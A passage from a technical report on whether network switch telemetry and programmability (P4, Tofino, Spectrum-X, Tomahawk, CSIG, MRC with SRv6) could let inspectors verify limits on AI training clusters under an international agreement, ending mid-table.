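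The program therefore settles only part of what the switch does. For the monitoring program, the division looks like this:

| Part | What the program fixes | What the control plane can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Which headers the chip recognizes | Little or nothing |
| Group tables | Key, possible actions, maximum size | Every entry, and so each card's group |
| Counters | How many there are and what increases them | Their current values |
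| Generated reports | How the pipeline fills them in | The interval, and whether the generator runs |
| Ports | Nothing | Speed, maximum packet size, on or off |
| Whole program | | Everything, by loading another program |

A host could run the agreed program unaltered and still produce false totals by entering cards under the wrong group. P4 partly solves this by letting the programmer write table entries into the source as constants, but the inspector would then have to approve a new version whenever the host changed a card's address. P4 has no protection against the problem in the last row.

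### What does not fit

Tofino's pipeline carries 512 bytes (4,096 bits) of header data. The payload of a full RoCE packet is eight times as large and bypasses the match-action stages. A program could inspect the start of a payload if the parser treated it as a header, but could not search the whole payload or compute statistics on the numbers inside.

Loops are awkward because a packet passes through each stage once, in order. Either the compiler has to lay out every repetition in hardware, or the program has to send the packet through the pipeline again, which takes capacity from other traffic. P4 added for-loops in 2024, but according to the P4 Consortium (2026), its language group is still considering whether the language should bound them or leave that to each chip.

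Cryptography needs many such repetitions. SHA-256, a common hash function, performs 64 rounds on every 64 bytes, and each round depends on the one before. Hashing a full RoCE payload would take 4,160 rounds, and a Tofino chip has only 12 or 20 stages. Tofino has circuits for CRC checksums, which are good for spreading flows over ports, but they can't replace a cryptographic hash because anyone can construct two messages with the same CRC. A separate processor would have to sign the reports, which should be easy at one batch per second.

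The hardest part may be combining the inspector's code with the rest of the switch's program. A P4 program defines the entire data plane, so the inspector's dozen lines cannot run separately beside the host's forwarding program. Someone has to merge the two and compile them together. *Programmable Network Devices* (Duda 2022), by a founder of the switch maker Arista, describes the resulting trouble. Customers wanted the standard features plus a few changes, but Arista did not want to share its P4 source, and the compiler made it hard to reserve stages for customers' code. Duda concluded that the industry lacked a model for joint development. Baldi (2019), at Cisco, described the main concern as "Do not break what works", because the vendor has tested its own code thoroughly and a customer's addition may disrupt it.

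Gal Malach, chief technical officer of the chip maker Xsight Labs, told The Next Platform, in *Upstart Xsight Labs Raises Up The Programmable Switch Banner High*, that adding a few lines to a program can invalidate the way the compiler fitted it into a Tofino-style pipeline. The programmer may then have to restructure the whole program or join two pipelines, which doubles latency and power. Malach's company sells a rival design, but Duda also calls fitting a P4 program into a real chip a major challenge. An inspector's program that fits one host's switches may therefore not fit another's.

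### Tofino's rise and end

Barefoot Networks, a startup, presented the Tofino switch chip in June 2016, and Intel bought the company three years later. Before Tofino, according to the Open Networking Foundation, most switch chips were programmed only by engineers at equipment makers. Intel advertised Tofino chips as fully programmable by their users, with no loss of speed and little or no increase in power use.

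Intel stopped developing new Tofino chips in January 2023. According to a reply to alvin2022 in the P4 forum thread *Suggestion for p4 programmable switches other than Intel Tofino*, it would keep making, selling and supporting both existing generations. In a notice dated August 7, 2024, Intel (2024) then set October 30, 2024 as the last day to order the original Tofino and Tofino 2, including the 12.8-terabit models, and February 28, 2025 as the last day for shipments.

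In January 2025, Intel released its Tofino software as open source. The release includes the Tofino part of the P4 compiler, the drivers and a software model of the chip (Chatterjee, 2025, *Intel's Tofino P4 Software is Now Open Source*). This is valuable for verification because an inspector and a host could each compile the same source on their own machines, compare the results, and then try the program on the model. However, the chips are no longer being supplied, so a treaty body could obtain Tofino switches only from existing stock.

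They would also have low capacity by the standards of AI clusters. Tofino 2 handles 12.8 terabits per second. Tomahawk 5, Broadcom's chip for data center switches, handles 51.2 and is widely used in the scale-out networks of the largest cloud companies, according to Broadcom (2025). Its successor, Tomahawk 6, handles 102.4, and Broadcom (2026) announced in March that the newer chip was shipping in production volume.

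According to Duda's talk, given eight months before Intel ended development, one reason programmable chips did not take over was that most buyers wanted ordinary forwarding, and the niche uses that needed new programs could not bring in enough sales. In Duda's experience, changing basic forwarding was also slow and difficult, even on programmable hardware.

### What buyers can program now

Vendors use "programmable" to mean different things. Martin Lund, who runs Cisco's chip business, told Burt in *Silicon One* that some competitors apply the word to chips that are only "table-driven", meaning that the customer can change the settings but not the code. A switch that supports P4 is not necessarily programmable either, because the vendor may use a P4 program only to describe what the switch does, without compiling it for the chip (XRdocs, *Introduction to P4 and P4Runtime*, 2018).

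An inspector also needs to know who is allowed to write the code.

| Product | Capacity (Tb/s) | What the buyer can program | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Silicon One G300 | 102.4 | Normally only settings; P4 code by special arrangement | The data plane program |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 | Mainly settings of built-in functions | The data plane's functions |
| Broadcom Trident 5-X12 | 16 | Data plane, in Broadcom's language NPL | Fixed hardware |
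| Xsight X2 | 12.8 | Data plane, in assembly language or P4 | Fixed hardware, such as queues |
| Asterfusion Lanting | 12.8 | The P4 part of the pipeline | Apparently, conventional forwarding blocks |
| NVIDIA BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 cards | One server's links | Packet handling, in a language based on P4 | Fixed hardware |
| FPGA switches | Varies | Circuits in the FPGA | Supplied building blocks and any separate switch chip |

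Cisco is the only company in the table that combines P4 with the capacity of a current AI switch. Its G300 chip runs code compiled from a P4 program, and Cisco says such code can provide additional telemetry. The data sheet from Cisco (2026) lists INT and Inband Flow Analyzer among the chip's functions, and in it Cisco promises "co-innovation" with customers. In practice, Cisco's engineers seem to write most of the code. The P4 Consortium describes P4 as how those engineers deliver features, and a contributor to another forum thread, *Future of P4 and buidling new device on P4*, writes that outsiders get the development kit only by special arrangement.

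Those engineers have added many features to existing chips. Sridharan, who works at Cisco, lists network address translation, group-based access rules and packet trimming among the features that Cisco developed after finalizing the hardware. Cisco also made its switches write congestion measurements into packet headers at full speed. Mattke (2026), in *One Throat to Choke, or Any Silicon You Want*, reports that a 51.2-terabit switch from 2024 received a new load-balancing method in a software upgrade because one large cloud company had asked for it. A per-group byte counter looks like a smaller change than these. Silicon One also has a programmable unit that can generate packets on a timer, which would be needed to send the counter's reports.

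Broadcom offers speed and programmability in different products. TechInsights' *Tomahawk 5 Switches At 51.2Tbps* describes Tomahawk as a line mainly for data centers, and Trident and Jericho as lines for enterprises and service providers. NPL is for Trident and Jericho. Only Broadcom's engineers could write new programs for Trident 3, but Gazettabyte reports that buyers of Trident 4 get a compiler and the source code of a base program. This might spare an inspector the problem that Duda described at Arista. Electronic Design also reports that customers' own programmers can alter Trident 4.

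The newer Trident 5-X12 accepts upgrades in the field, including new telemetry, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Broadcom Introduces Industry's First Switch with On-Chip Neural Network*. But it has less than a sixth of Tomahawk 6's capacity. Tomahawk's buyers depend on the features Broadcom has built in, which include some metrics that users can define.

Xsight's X2 gives outsiders the most freedom. Each of its 3,072 small processor cores runs a program on a packet from start to finish, instead of passing the packet through a fixed row of stages, and Xsight has published the cores' instruction set. Ruffy and Gurevich, who work at Xsight, explain that a complex program always compiles but runs more slowly. The inspector's code therefore doesn't have to fit between the host's stages, but it could slow the host's traffic.

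Xsight's own P4 compiler was still in development in October 2025. In January 2026, Weatherford and Carney (2026) said in *The X Series Architecting for High Performance Scale with Xsight Labs* that it was due in early 2027. Oxide, a customer that builds cloud computers, had already written one. The X2 has been in mass production since the summer of 2025, mainly for small installations such as one or two racks, base stations and satellites. In July 2026, Xsight Labs (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were still evaluating its chips in their laboratories.

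Lanting is a Chinese chip meant to replace Tofino. Asterfusion's *ZenosIC Lanting* (2024) describes four pipelines of 3.2 terabits each and a P4 compiler that a partner was already using. A large cloud provider had finished testing Lanting in gateways at the edge of its data centers, and Asterfusion planned to begin general sales of the first hardware in the third quarter of 2025. But the company offers switches with a faster Marvell chip for AI networks.

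Most other P4 hardware consists of network cards. *P4 Update 2026* (Ebisawa, 2026) lists seven products, and only two of them, Silicon One and the X2, are switch chips. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, programs in NVIDIA's P4-based language can run on BlueField-3 and on ConnectX-9, a card for AI servers. The monitoring program would do the same work on these cards, and the switches would not need to change. The drawback is that the inspector would have to check more devices. If 4,000 chips have one card each, there are 4,000 copies of the program to check. Sixteen leaf switches could serve the same cards if each used 256 of its 512 ports for servers.

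FPGAs are the most flexible option because the buyer defines the circuits and can include cryptography. Trading firms run their own algorithms on Arista's FPGA switches, and Netnod, a Swedish timing service, runs a secure time server on them. Some models combine the FPGA with an ordinary switch chip, so customers can run their own code without changing the forwarding program. But these are specialized devices that can't replace a large AI switch.

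### Routes open to a treaty body

A treaty body could write its own program today for the X2, Trident or, if the hardware is on sale, Lanting. It would need an agreement with Cisco before it could write one for the switches that large AI clusters use.

Replacing those switches with smaller programmable ones would be expensive. Tomahawk 6 and the G300 can each connect 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second, while a 12.8-terabit chip can connect 64. Providing 512 outward ports at full speed would take 24 of the smaller chips, 16 with half their ports facing outward and 8 to connect those 16. Many packets would then cross three chips instead of one. At just under 200 watts each, 24 X2s would draw almost 4.8 kilowatts, whereas Weatherford expects a single switch of about 100 terabits to need about one kilowatt.

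A small programmable switch makes more sense where the agreement keeps traffic low, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow links between groups of chips. One X2 could connect 128 such groups at 100 gigabits per second each. Serving a language model would use only a small fraction of that capacity, and the ports can also run as slowly as 10 gigabits per second. The inspector's program would count the traffic on exactly the links that the agreement limits. The host would have to give up the fast network between groups, so this would not work for a cluster that is allowed to run large training jobs.

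For a cluster that keeps its present network, the most realistic option is a telemetry function from the switch vendor, either one the switch already has or an addition like those Cisco has made for its customers. The vendor can fit the function into its own forwarding program and test the two together, but the inspector then has to trust the vendor. Under Cankaya's assumption that a government and its companies act together, a Chinese inspector could not take Cisco's word for what a switch in the United States counts, and an American inspector would have the same difficulty with a Chinese chip. Both sides would want to see the source code, which Arista was reluctant to share even with its own customers.

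## What telemetry do AI network switches already collect?

Vendors designed the telemetry in AI switches for engineers who need to find a slow link or a faulty cable. Most of it describes ports and queues, such as how many bytes left through a port in a given period or how much traffic was waiting there. These figures show how busy part of the network was, but not which packets were responsible. Some switches can also report on single packets. An inspector would want such reports, or at least a way to calculate each packet's route, to compare one switch's figures with another's. For example, a packet that leaf 12 sent to spine 4 should appear in both switches' figures.

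*CSIG Telemetry At Layer 2* (Bottorff, Karp and colleagues, 2026) shows traffic from a switch that serves GPU racks at Google. Averages over one second hide the bursts and idle gaps of AI training, which are visible at intervals of 100 microseconds.

### NVIDIA Spectrum-X

Spectrum-X combines NVIDIA's Ethernet switches and network cards. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues report in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) that customers run the system in tens of clusters, with more than a million GPUs in total.

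A large Spectrum-X network consists of several planes, separate networks that meet only at the servers. An 800-gigabit network card may have four 200-gigabit ports, each leading to a different plane. For each packet, the card rules out planes that have failed or are congested on the way to the destination, then chooses the remaining plane with the shortest queue inside the card.

Within the plane, the switches use adaptive routing. For each packet, a leaf switch does the following:

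1. It looks up the destination and finds the output ports that lead there.
2. It gives each of these ports a rough score for the length of its queue, which it samples more than once per microsecond.
3. It sends the packet through one of the ports with the best scores.

Packets from the same transfer may leave by different ports, and the switch does not record which transfer used which port. In production, more than 97% of traffic tolerates reordering and so can be routed this way.

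The switch has to choose an output port quickly, because queues grow when its information about them is out of date. Khashab and colleagues show this for a switch with 256 output ports. With a delay of 100 nanoseconds, the queues stayed short. At one microsecond they were almost five times as long, and at 2.5 microseconds the switch was in effect choosing at random.

This speed makes it very hard to work out a packet's route afterwards. The fastest time series Khashab and colleagues describe has a sample every 100 microseconds, and a 51.2-terabit switch can forward about 150,000 full-sized packets in that time. Even a perfect record of the queues might not be enough. An inspector would also need the rule for breaking ties, because several ports can share the best score, and the weights that the control plane gives the switches to steer traffic away from broken links elsewhere.

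### What Spectrum-X reports

Spectrum-X switches produce bandwidth histograms with a resolution of one microsecond. A histogram counts how often a port's bandwidth falls into each range. For example, it might show that a port was idle 35% of the time and near full speed for most of the rest. It condenses a million measurements per second into a few numbers, but does not record their order.

Khashab and colleagues use the histograms to find stragglers, which are servers that delay a collective operation. The network cards of healthy servers alternate between running at full speed and sitting idle while they wait for the straggler, whose own bandwidth fluctuates. The method works even if the cause of the delay is unrelated to the network.

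High-frequency telemetry records the order of events. Switches and cards take a sample every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. The switch samples cover output queues, bandwidth and priority flow control (PFC), the messages a device sends to pause traffic from its neighbor. Engineers can see all three on one timeline.

In one case, the samples showed sharp drops in bandwidth during a training benchmark. Engineers traced the drops to a background process on the servers and stopped it. The cards still did not reach full speed, which led the engineers to an error in the settings for NCCL, NVIDIA's software for collectives.

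Adaptive routing also makes faults easier to spot, because it should spread traffic evenly over a leaf switch's links to the spines. NVIDIA says the only possible reason for an imbalance is that leaf switches have different settings. Khashab and colleagues list more causes, including misconfigured cards, misconfigured collective software and faulty hardware.

If each of 32 uplinks carries about a thirty-second of every transfer, an inspector can use their counters to find the total leaving the leaf switch, but not where it went. The ports that face the servers are more useful because each connects to a single network card, so its counter shows how much that card sent or received through that plane.

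The examples in NVIDIA's blog post about Spectrum-X telemetry are all totals. The post also says that switch telemetry may show "the actual routing decisions made", which could give the impression that Spectrum-X traces single packets. In one example, a language model's training lost bandwidth at irregular intervals. A counter on the network cards showed many retransmitted packets, and another counter showed errors on one port of a spine switch. Bandwidth recovered after engineers disabled the port.

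The telemetry described in the post and the paper by Khashab and colleagues shows the combined result of many routing decisions at each port. Neither source describes a record of which port a particular packet took. An inspector should ask NVIDIA for a specification of any per-packet record before planning to use one.

NVIDIA's NetQ software collects the data from switches, cards, GPUs, servers and the job scheduler. Spectrum-X can also export telemetry through two open interfaces, OpenTelemetry and gNMI, so an inspector's collector would not have to come from NVIDIA.

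### Broadcom's Tomahawk family

Broadcom's most detailed public account of Tomahawk telemetry covers Tomahawk Ultra, a 51.2-terabit chip for supercomputers and scale-up networks. *Tomahawk Ultra* (Kalkunte and Khamisy, 2025) lists queue lengths, packet delays, congestion statistics and dropped packets among the chip's measurements, at microsecond resolution.

Users can write a Python program that combines these measurements into new metrics. For example, a user might combine a port's queue lengths and delays into a measure of its congestion. A dedicated processor on the chip calculates the results, and the switch can export them or act on them immediately.

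This programming is more limited than P4. The Python program uses the chip's existing measurements and does not appear to change how the chip reads packets. An inspector probably could not use it to count bytes between groups of network cards unless the chip already kept such counts.

Tomahawk Ultra can also report on single packets. It supports Inband Flow Analyzer, which could give an inspector a selected packet's recorded route, and a more compact method called congestion signaling (CSIG).

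Tomahawk Ultra could also cover traffic inside a pod, which scale-out switches miss. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) describes scale-up networks in which one layer of Ethernet switches connects 128, 256, 512 or more AI chips. In such a cluster, an inspector could ask for telemetry on traffic that now often runs over NVLink.

Two features of Tomahawk Ultra would complicate the inspector's work:

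- To save space, packets can carry a short "AI Fabric Header" with addresses of 2 or 4 bytes instead of the usual Ethernet and IP headers. Each operator decides what the addresses mean, so the inspector would need the operator's list.
- Like some InfiniBand and NVLink switches, it can add up the numbers of a collective. If it receives numbers from eight chips and sends on only the sum, much less data leaves the switch than enters it. A simple comparison of incoming and outgoing bytes would wrongly suggest that data had disappeared.

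Kalkunte and Khamisy do not cover Tomahawk 5 and 6, the chips that Broadcom sells for scale-out networks, so an inspector would have to check separately which of these functions those chips have.

### CSIG: the worst point on the route

CSIG keeps only the worst value on the route, so the packet does not grow at every switch as it does with INT-MD. In a 2023 presentation to IEEE, the engineering association that standardizes Ethernet, CSIG's developers also listed added delay and power use in the switch as drawbacks of earlier in-band methods.

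The sender adds a tag of 4 or 8 bytes to the packet and requests one of four measurements:

- the lowest available bandwidth on any link
- the lowest available bandwidth as a percentage of the link's capacity
- the longest delay in any switch
- the fullest queue, as a percentage, at the moment the packet leaves it

Each switch compares its own value with the one in the tag and, if its own is worse, replaces the tag's value and location with its own. The receiver then gets the bottleneck's value and usually returns it to the sender, which can adjust its speed or change the route.

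A switch calculates the available bandwidth as

*p* − *m* / *t*,

where *p* is the speed of the port and *m* the number of bits it sent during an interval *t*. If a 400-gigabit port sent 30 megabits in 100 microseconds, it was running at 300 gigabits per second and had 100 to spare. All switches must use the same interval and round the result in the same way, or the comparison would be meaningless. The delay measurement, like INT's hop latency, needs no synchronized clocks.

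Bottorff and colleagues give an example with five switches:

| Measurement | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Switch 4 | Switch 5 | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available bandwidth (Gb/s) | 100 | 95 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 20, from switch 5 |
| Available share of capacity | 12.5% | 95% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 12.5%, from switch 1 |
| Delay (microseconds) | 10 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 8 | 18, from switch 3 |

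Each of the three measurements identifies a different switch. Switch 1 has the most spare bandwidth, at 100 gigabits, but its link appears to be an 800-gigabit one, so only an eighth of its capacity is free. A tag holds one measurement, so the sender needs three packets to get all three results.

CSIG therefore cannot replace a path record, because each tag identifies only one switch and not the other four. Combining tags from several packets would not reliably identify the rest, especially if the network sends those packets over different routes.

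The 4-byte tag is also coarse. It has 5 bits for the value, enough for 32 levels, and 6 bits for the location, enough for 64 places. The 8-byte tag has 20 bits for the value and 15 for the location, enough for about a million levels and 32,768 places. Google uses the 4-byte tag because its layout matches that of the VLAN tag, a common label in Ethernet packets. Some existing switches can therefore support CSIG after a firmware change, whereas the 8-byte tag needs new chips.

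### Google's deployment and Ultra Ethernet

According to Vaidya, Google's paper on its experience with CSIG was on the program of SIGCOMM 2026, a leading networking conference. Ravi, Karp and colleagues (2026) report in *CSIG* that senders cut the median time for a request between servers by 20% in production when they used the signals to increase their sending rates more quickly. These senders also left 60% less bandwidth unclaimed. Google validated CSIG on four generations of network cards and five generations of commodity switches, the fastest of which has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second.

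Google also uses CSIG to observe training. For one production job on its TPUs, engineers mapped the mean available bandwidth between each part of the cluster and every other part. They also mapped where the job's transfers were most often bottlenecked. Port counters alone could not produce these maps, because they do not separate one job's packets from another's.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that develops Ethernet standards for AI and supercomputers, is turning CSIG into a common specification. In *Congestion Signaling* (2025), the group announced that CSIG would appear in version 1.1 of its standard in the first quarter of 2026. The schedule seems to have slipped, since the group's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) still covered corrections to version 1.0 in July. Vaidya listed CSIG as part of version 1.1 a month later, but that does not establish that the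 group has published it.

Under the consortium's draft, the sender can tag either the host's own packets or probes. A switch must remove the tag before it forwards a packet to a neighbor that does not support CSIG. One older switch on the route can therefore end the measurement early, so an inspector should not treat a missing tag as evidence of tampering.

CSIG normally delivers its results to the servers and network cards at the ends of the route. An inspector would have to collect them there or have the last switch extract them. Bottorff and colleagues propose an option for switches to start and end the measurement themselves, which would let CSIG work with any transport protocol.

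### Cisco, Arista and SONiC

Cisco's G300 supports INT and Inband Flow Analyzer, which can record a packet's route. A Cisco engineer co-edits the CSIG draft.

Arista's EOS and the open-source SONiC are operating systems that run on a switch's processor. They can only export what the switching chip measures, and SONiC runs on chips from several vendors. An inspector who knows only that a switch runs SONiC therefore knows little about the available telemetry. The inspector would also need the chip model, the software version and a list of the functions the host has enabled.

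The SONiC project has published a design for a watchdog for PFC storms, in which pause messages spread from switch to switch and block traffic. Khashab and colleagues use such a watchdog as a safeguard in Spectrum-X, although they have seen no storms in more than two years of operation. The watchdog monitors pauses in traffic but does not trace packets.

OpenAI and Microsoft use both SONiC and EOS in their training clusters. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, describes SONiC on NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-5 switches, and EOS on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5. For these systems, the paper documents a forwarding method in which the sender chooses the whole route.

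### MRC: the sender chooses the route

Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) is an extension of RoCE. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA as partners in its development. OpenAI uses MRC in all its largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 chips, including the one in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

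Like Spectrum-X, these clusters have several planes. In one design, an 800-gigabit network card has eight 100-gigabit ports, each on its own plane. At that port speed, a 51.2-terabit switch can have 512 ports. Each leaf switch uses 256 for network cards and 256 for spine switches, and each spine switch connects to 512 leaves. Two tiers can therefore connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 cards.

Two cards under different leaf switches can reach each other through any of 256 spines on each of eight planes, which makes 2,048 routes. MRC uses packet spraying to spread every transfer over many of these routes. Packets arrive out of order, but each contains the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store it immediately.

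MRC labels each packet with a 32-bit "entropy value". On an ordinary network, switches include this number in the calculation that selects an output port. Changing the number usually changes the route, but the sender has no information about which route the packet will then take. In OpenAI's and Microsoft's clusters, the bits of the entropy value specify the route directly, and eleven bits would be enough to distinguish 2,048 routes.

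When a connection starts, the card typically chooses 128 to 256 entropy values, with the same number for each plane, and uses a different one for each packet. Switches mark packets that meet congestion, and the receiver reports the affected entropy value to the sender, which avoids that route for a while. If a packet is lost, the sender replaces its route with another on the same plane. It later probes the old route to check whether it works again.

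MRC switches do not use PFC. When a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the payload and forward only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the data again. An inspector who compares byte counts would have to allow for this, because fewer bytes then leave the switch than entered it.

### One packet through a two-tier network

The sender's card turns the entropy value into an address for SRv6, a form of source routing. The first 32 bits of this 128-bit IPv6 address are the same throughout the network. The other 96 hold up to six 16-bit numbers, each identifying either the destination or a switch on the route. The card puts the address in an additional header in front of the original packet.

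*SRv6 for Deterministic Path Placement in AI Backends* (Filsfils, Camarillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with actual addresses, in which a packet goes through leaf 1 (numbered 0100), spine 5 (0500) and leaf 3 (0300).

| Switch | Destination address on arrival | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 5f00:0:0100:0500:0300:: | Recognizes 0100 as its own number, deletes it, looks up 0500 and sends the packet to spine 5 |
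| Spine 5 | 5f00:0:0500:0300:: | Deletes 0500, looks up 0300 and sends the packet to leaf 3 |
| Leaf 3 | 5f00:0:0300:: | Recognizes 0300 as the last number, removes the additional header and sends the original packet to the receiving card |

In the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, the address also contains a number for the destination, and the receiving card removes the extra header.

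If spine 5 becomes congested, the sender writes 0600 instead of 0500, and the next packet goes through spine 6. The switches need no new instructions because each has a static table that links the numbers to output ports. The operator sets up the table when installing the switch and generally never changes it. OpenAI and Microsoft have turned off dynamic routing, in which switches exchange information and recalculate their routes after a failure, because it interfered with how MRC selects paths.

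The address shrinks as the packet travels, so the numbers for leaf 1 and spine 5 are gone by the time it reaches leaf 3. The entropy value stays intact because the receiver has to send it back with its congestion reports. Anyone who knows the cluster's addressing rules can rebuild the address from this value. The sender's card builds the address by the same rules, taking a template for the destination from a configuration file and filling in the plane and uplink from the entropy value.

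### Calculating a route or recording it

With MRC and SRv6, an inspector could calculate a packet's route from three things:

- the packet's header as the sender's card transmitted it, or its entropy value and the address template
- the static tables of the switches
- a map of the cables

The inspector could copy the tables and the map once and occasionally check that they had not changed. Neither the switches nor the packets would have to carry extra telemetry. A connection uses a limited set of entropy values at a time, so the inspector could also list all of the connection's current routes without looking at every packet.

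The calculation gives the route that the sender requested. If someone has changed a table or moved a cable, the packet takes a different route, but its header looks the same. The calculation also doesn't show delays, queue lengths or where a packet was lost. Finding these would still require port counters and queue measurements.

Under adaptive routing, a packet's header contains its destination but not its route. In a two-tier network, once the sending card has picked a plane, the positions of the sending and receiving cards determine both leaf switches, so only the spine is unknown. A record from any one of the three switches can identify the spine: the first leaf's output port, the spine's own identity, or the last leaf's input port. Where several parallel cables join a leaf and a spine, an inspector who wanted to know which cable the packet took would need a record from a port at one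 end of that cable. A three-tier network involves more routing choices, so it needs more records.

Ordinary Ethernet networks are between these cases. Their switches choose a port by applying a fixed formula to the packet header, so an inspector who knew the formula and all the current tables could in principle repeat the calculation. Araujo and colleagues found the relationship between an entropy value and a physical route too complicated under this method, and adopted SRv6 partly because they wanted to identify broken links exactly. Dynamic routing also makes the calculation harder to repeat because it changes the tables after failures.

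An inspector cannot tell from the switch model which case applies. OpenAI and Microsoft run MRC on NVIDIA's Spectrum switches, and NVIDIA sells switches from the same family for adaptive routing. The inspector would have to examine how the host has configured the switches.

It is also unclear whether adaptive routing or source routing will become more common. Khashab and colleagues compared adaptive routing with a form of source routing that, like MRC, encodes both the plane and the route within it in one value. With four all-to-all exchanges running at once on 32 servers, Spectrum-X reached about 92 gigabytes per second, while source routing fluctuated between 55 and 80. But Araujo and colleagues, who include engineers from NVIDIA, measured up to 92 gigabytes per second with MRC on 42,000 GPUs. In their test each server exchanged data only with a neighbor, a much easier pattern, so the two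 results do not settle the question.

MRC clusters still collect conventional telemetry. Switches report when links fail, network cards count lost packets, and probes test every link each millisecond. When one optical transceiver malfunctioned, the cards and switches recorded slightly different times for the same link failures. An inspector would have to expect small differences like these even between devices that nobody has tampered with.

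The table compares the platforms and functions by what an inspector could get from each.

| Platform or function | What it measures | How often | Which device | Packets, queues or ports | Route of a packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-X histograms | Bandwidth | Every microsecond, combined into a histogram | Switch | Ports | No |
| Spectrum-X high-frequency telemetry | Bandwidth, queues, PFC pauses | Every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds | Switches and network cards | Queues and ports | No |
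| Tomahawk Ultra metrics | Queue lengths, delays, drops and combinations that users define | At a resolution of microseconds | Switch | Mainly queues and ports | No |
| CSIG | The worst bandwidth, delay or queue on the route | On every tagged packet | Switches measure; the receiver reads the result | Packets | One location only |
| Inband Flow Analyzer on Tomahawk Ultra and Cisco G300; INT on G300 | A record from each switch | On every selected packet | Switches | Packets | Yes, recorded by the switches |
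| SONiC and Arista EOS | What the chip underneath offers | Depends on chip and settings | Switch | Depends on the chip | Depends on the chip |
| MRC with SRv6 | Congestion and loss on each route | Continuously, from the sender's own traffic | Network card | Packets | Yes, calculated from the header and static tables |

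## What can network metadata show about the computation being run?

An agreement on AI would set rules for computations, but telemetry describes packets, queues and ports. The table lists four questions that verifiers might need to answer and the records relevant to each.

| Question | Most useful records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips worked together? | Source and destination addresses | Traffic inside a scale-up network is missing |
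| For how long? | Timestamps and running byte totals | Jobs stop and restart |
| Were they training a model or serving one? | Size, direction and timing of the transfers between each pair of network cards | Some serving looks like training |
| How much computation did they do? | None directly | Computation can rise while traffic falls |

The addresses belong to network cards, but an inspector can usually use them to count chips. AI data centers typically give each GPU its own card, according to *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study of Alibaba's cloud.

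The duration of a training run is hard to establish because one run can look like several shorter ones. More than half of the containers (packaged software environments) in which Alibaba's customers train models last less than an hour. Many of these are tests, but a run of several months also stops after faults and resumes from a saved copy, with new connections between the cards. To measure the whole run, an inspector would have to add up all the periods in which the same cards did similar work.

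### Four ways to divide a model

Engineers have four common ways of dividing a large model's work between chips, and big training jobs usually combine several of them.

| Parallelism | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange | What scale-out switches can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A share of the training data, with its own copy of the model | Gradients, once per training step | Large exchanges at regular intervals |
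| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within every layer | Usually nothing, because the chips share a server or pod |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | Intermediate results, called activations, and in training also gradients | Small transfers of equal size between neighbors |
| Expert | Some of the model's "experts", parts that each process only some of the text | Activations, sent to the chosen experts and back | Bursts between many chips, in varying sizes |

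Data parallelism accounts for most of the traffic outside the server. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports 7.5 times as much data-parallel traffic as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as much for a GPT model.

The pattern is also sparse. Liu and colleagues describe a job on 512 GPUs that combines eight-way data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Each network card could have exchanged data with the 64 cards in its part of the network, but it used only nine destinations. Nine would match a GPU's seven counterparts in the other copies of the model plus its two neighbors in the pipeline.

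Training traffic is more predictable than ordinary data center traffic because each transfer starts only after a particular calculation finishes. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), even individual transfers are predictable in training, whereas only the totals are predictable in a conventional cloud.

In a pipeline, the direction of the traffic can distinguish training from serving. Suppose the activations for one token (a word or part of a word) are 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. Each stage then sends 16 kilobytes per token to the next stage. In training, about 16 kilobytes of gradients per token come back. In serving, the last stage only has to return the token it chose, which takes a few bytes.

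Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference for enforcement, with custom network equipment that lets data flow through a pipeline in only one direction. They are unsure how easily a host could get around this restriction. An inspector who only wanted to detect training could compare the byte counts in the two directions without new equipment.

### The traffic of one all-reduce

In data parallelism, the chips add up their gradients with an all-reduce. A common method arranges *N* participants in a ring and cuts each one's gradients into *N* pieces:

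1. Each participant sends one piece to the next participant, which adds its own numbers to it. After *N* − 1 rounds, each participant holds one piece of the final sum.
2. The participants pass the finished pieces around the ring for another *N* − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them.

Each participant sends 1/*N* of the gradients in each round. If the gradients take up *G* bytes, it sends a total of

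2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *G*.

With 1,024 participants and 2 gigabytes of gradients, the exchange moves about 4 gigabytes per participant per step. An 800-gigabit-per-second link carries 100 gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes at least about 40 milliseconds.

The formula gives almost the same result for any large *N*. With 64 participants, each would send 3.94 gigabytes, 1.5% less. An inspector therefore cannot tell the size of a job from one card's traffic and has to trace the addresses from card to card around the ring.

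The total also depends on how the gradients are added up. If the switches do it, each participant sends its 2 gigabytes only once, and an inspector who assumed a ring would conclude that the model was half its actual size.

### Why bytes do not measure computation

Two gigabytes of gradients, at 2 bytes each, correspond to a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, also called weights). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If each chip processes *T* tokens between exchanges, it performs 6 × 10⁹ × *T* operations and sends about 4 × 10⁹ bytes, which is

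1.5 × *T* operations per byte.

The size of the model cancels out, and the result depends on *T*, which the host chooses. Here are two settings for a chip that achieves 400 trillion operations per second, assuming that it does not calculate while it communicates:

| Tokens per chip between exchanges | Operations | Calculation | Exchange | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
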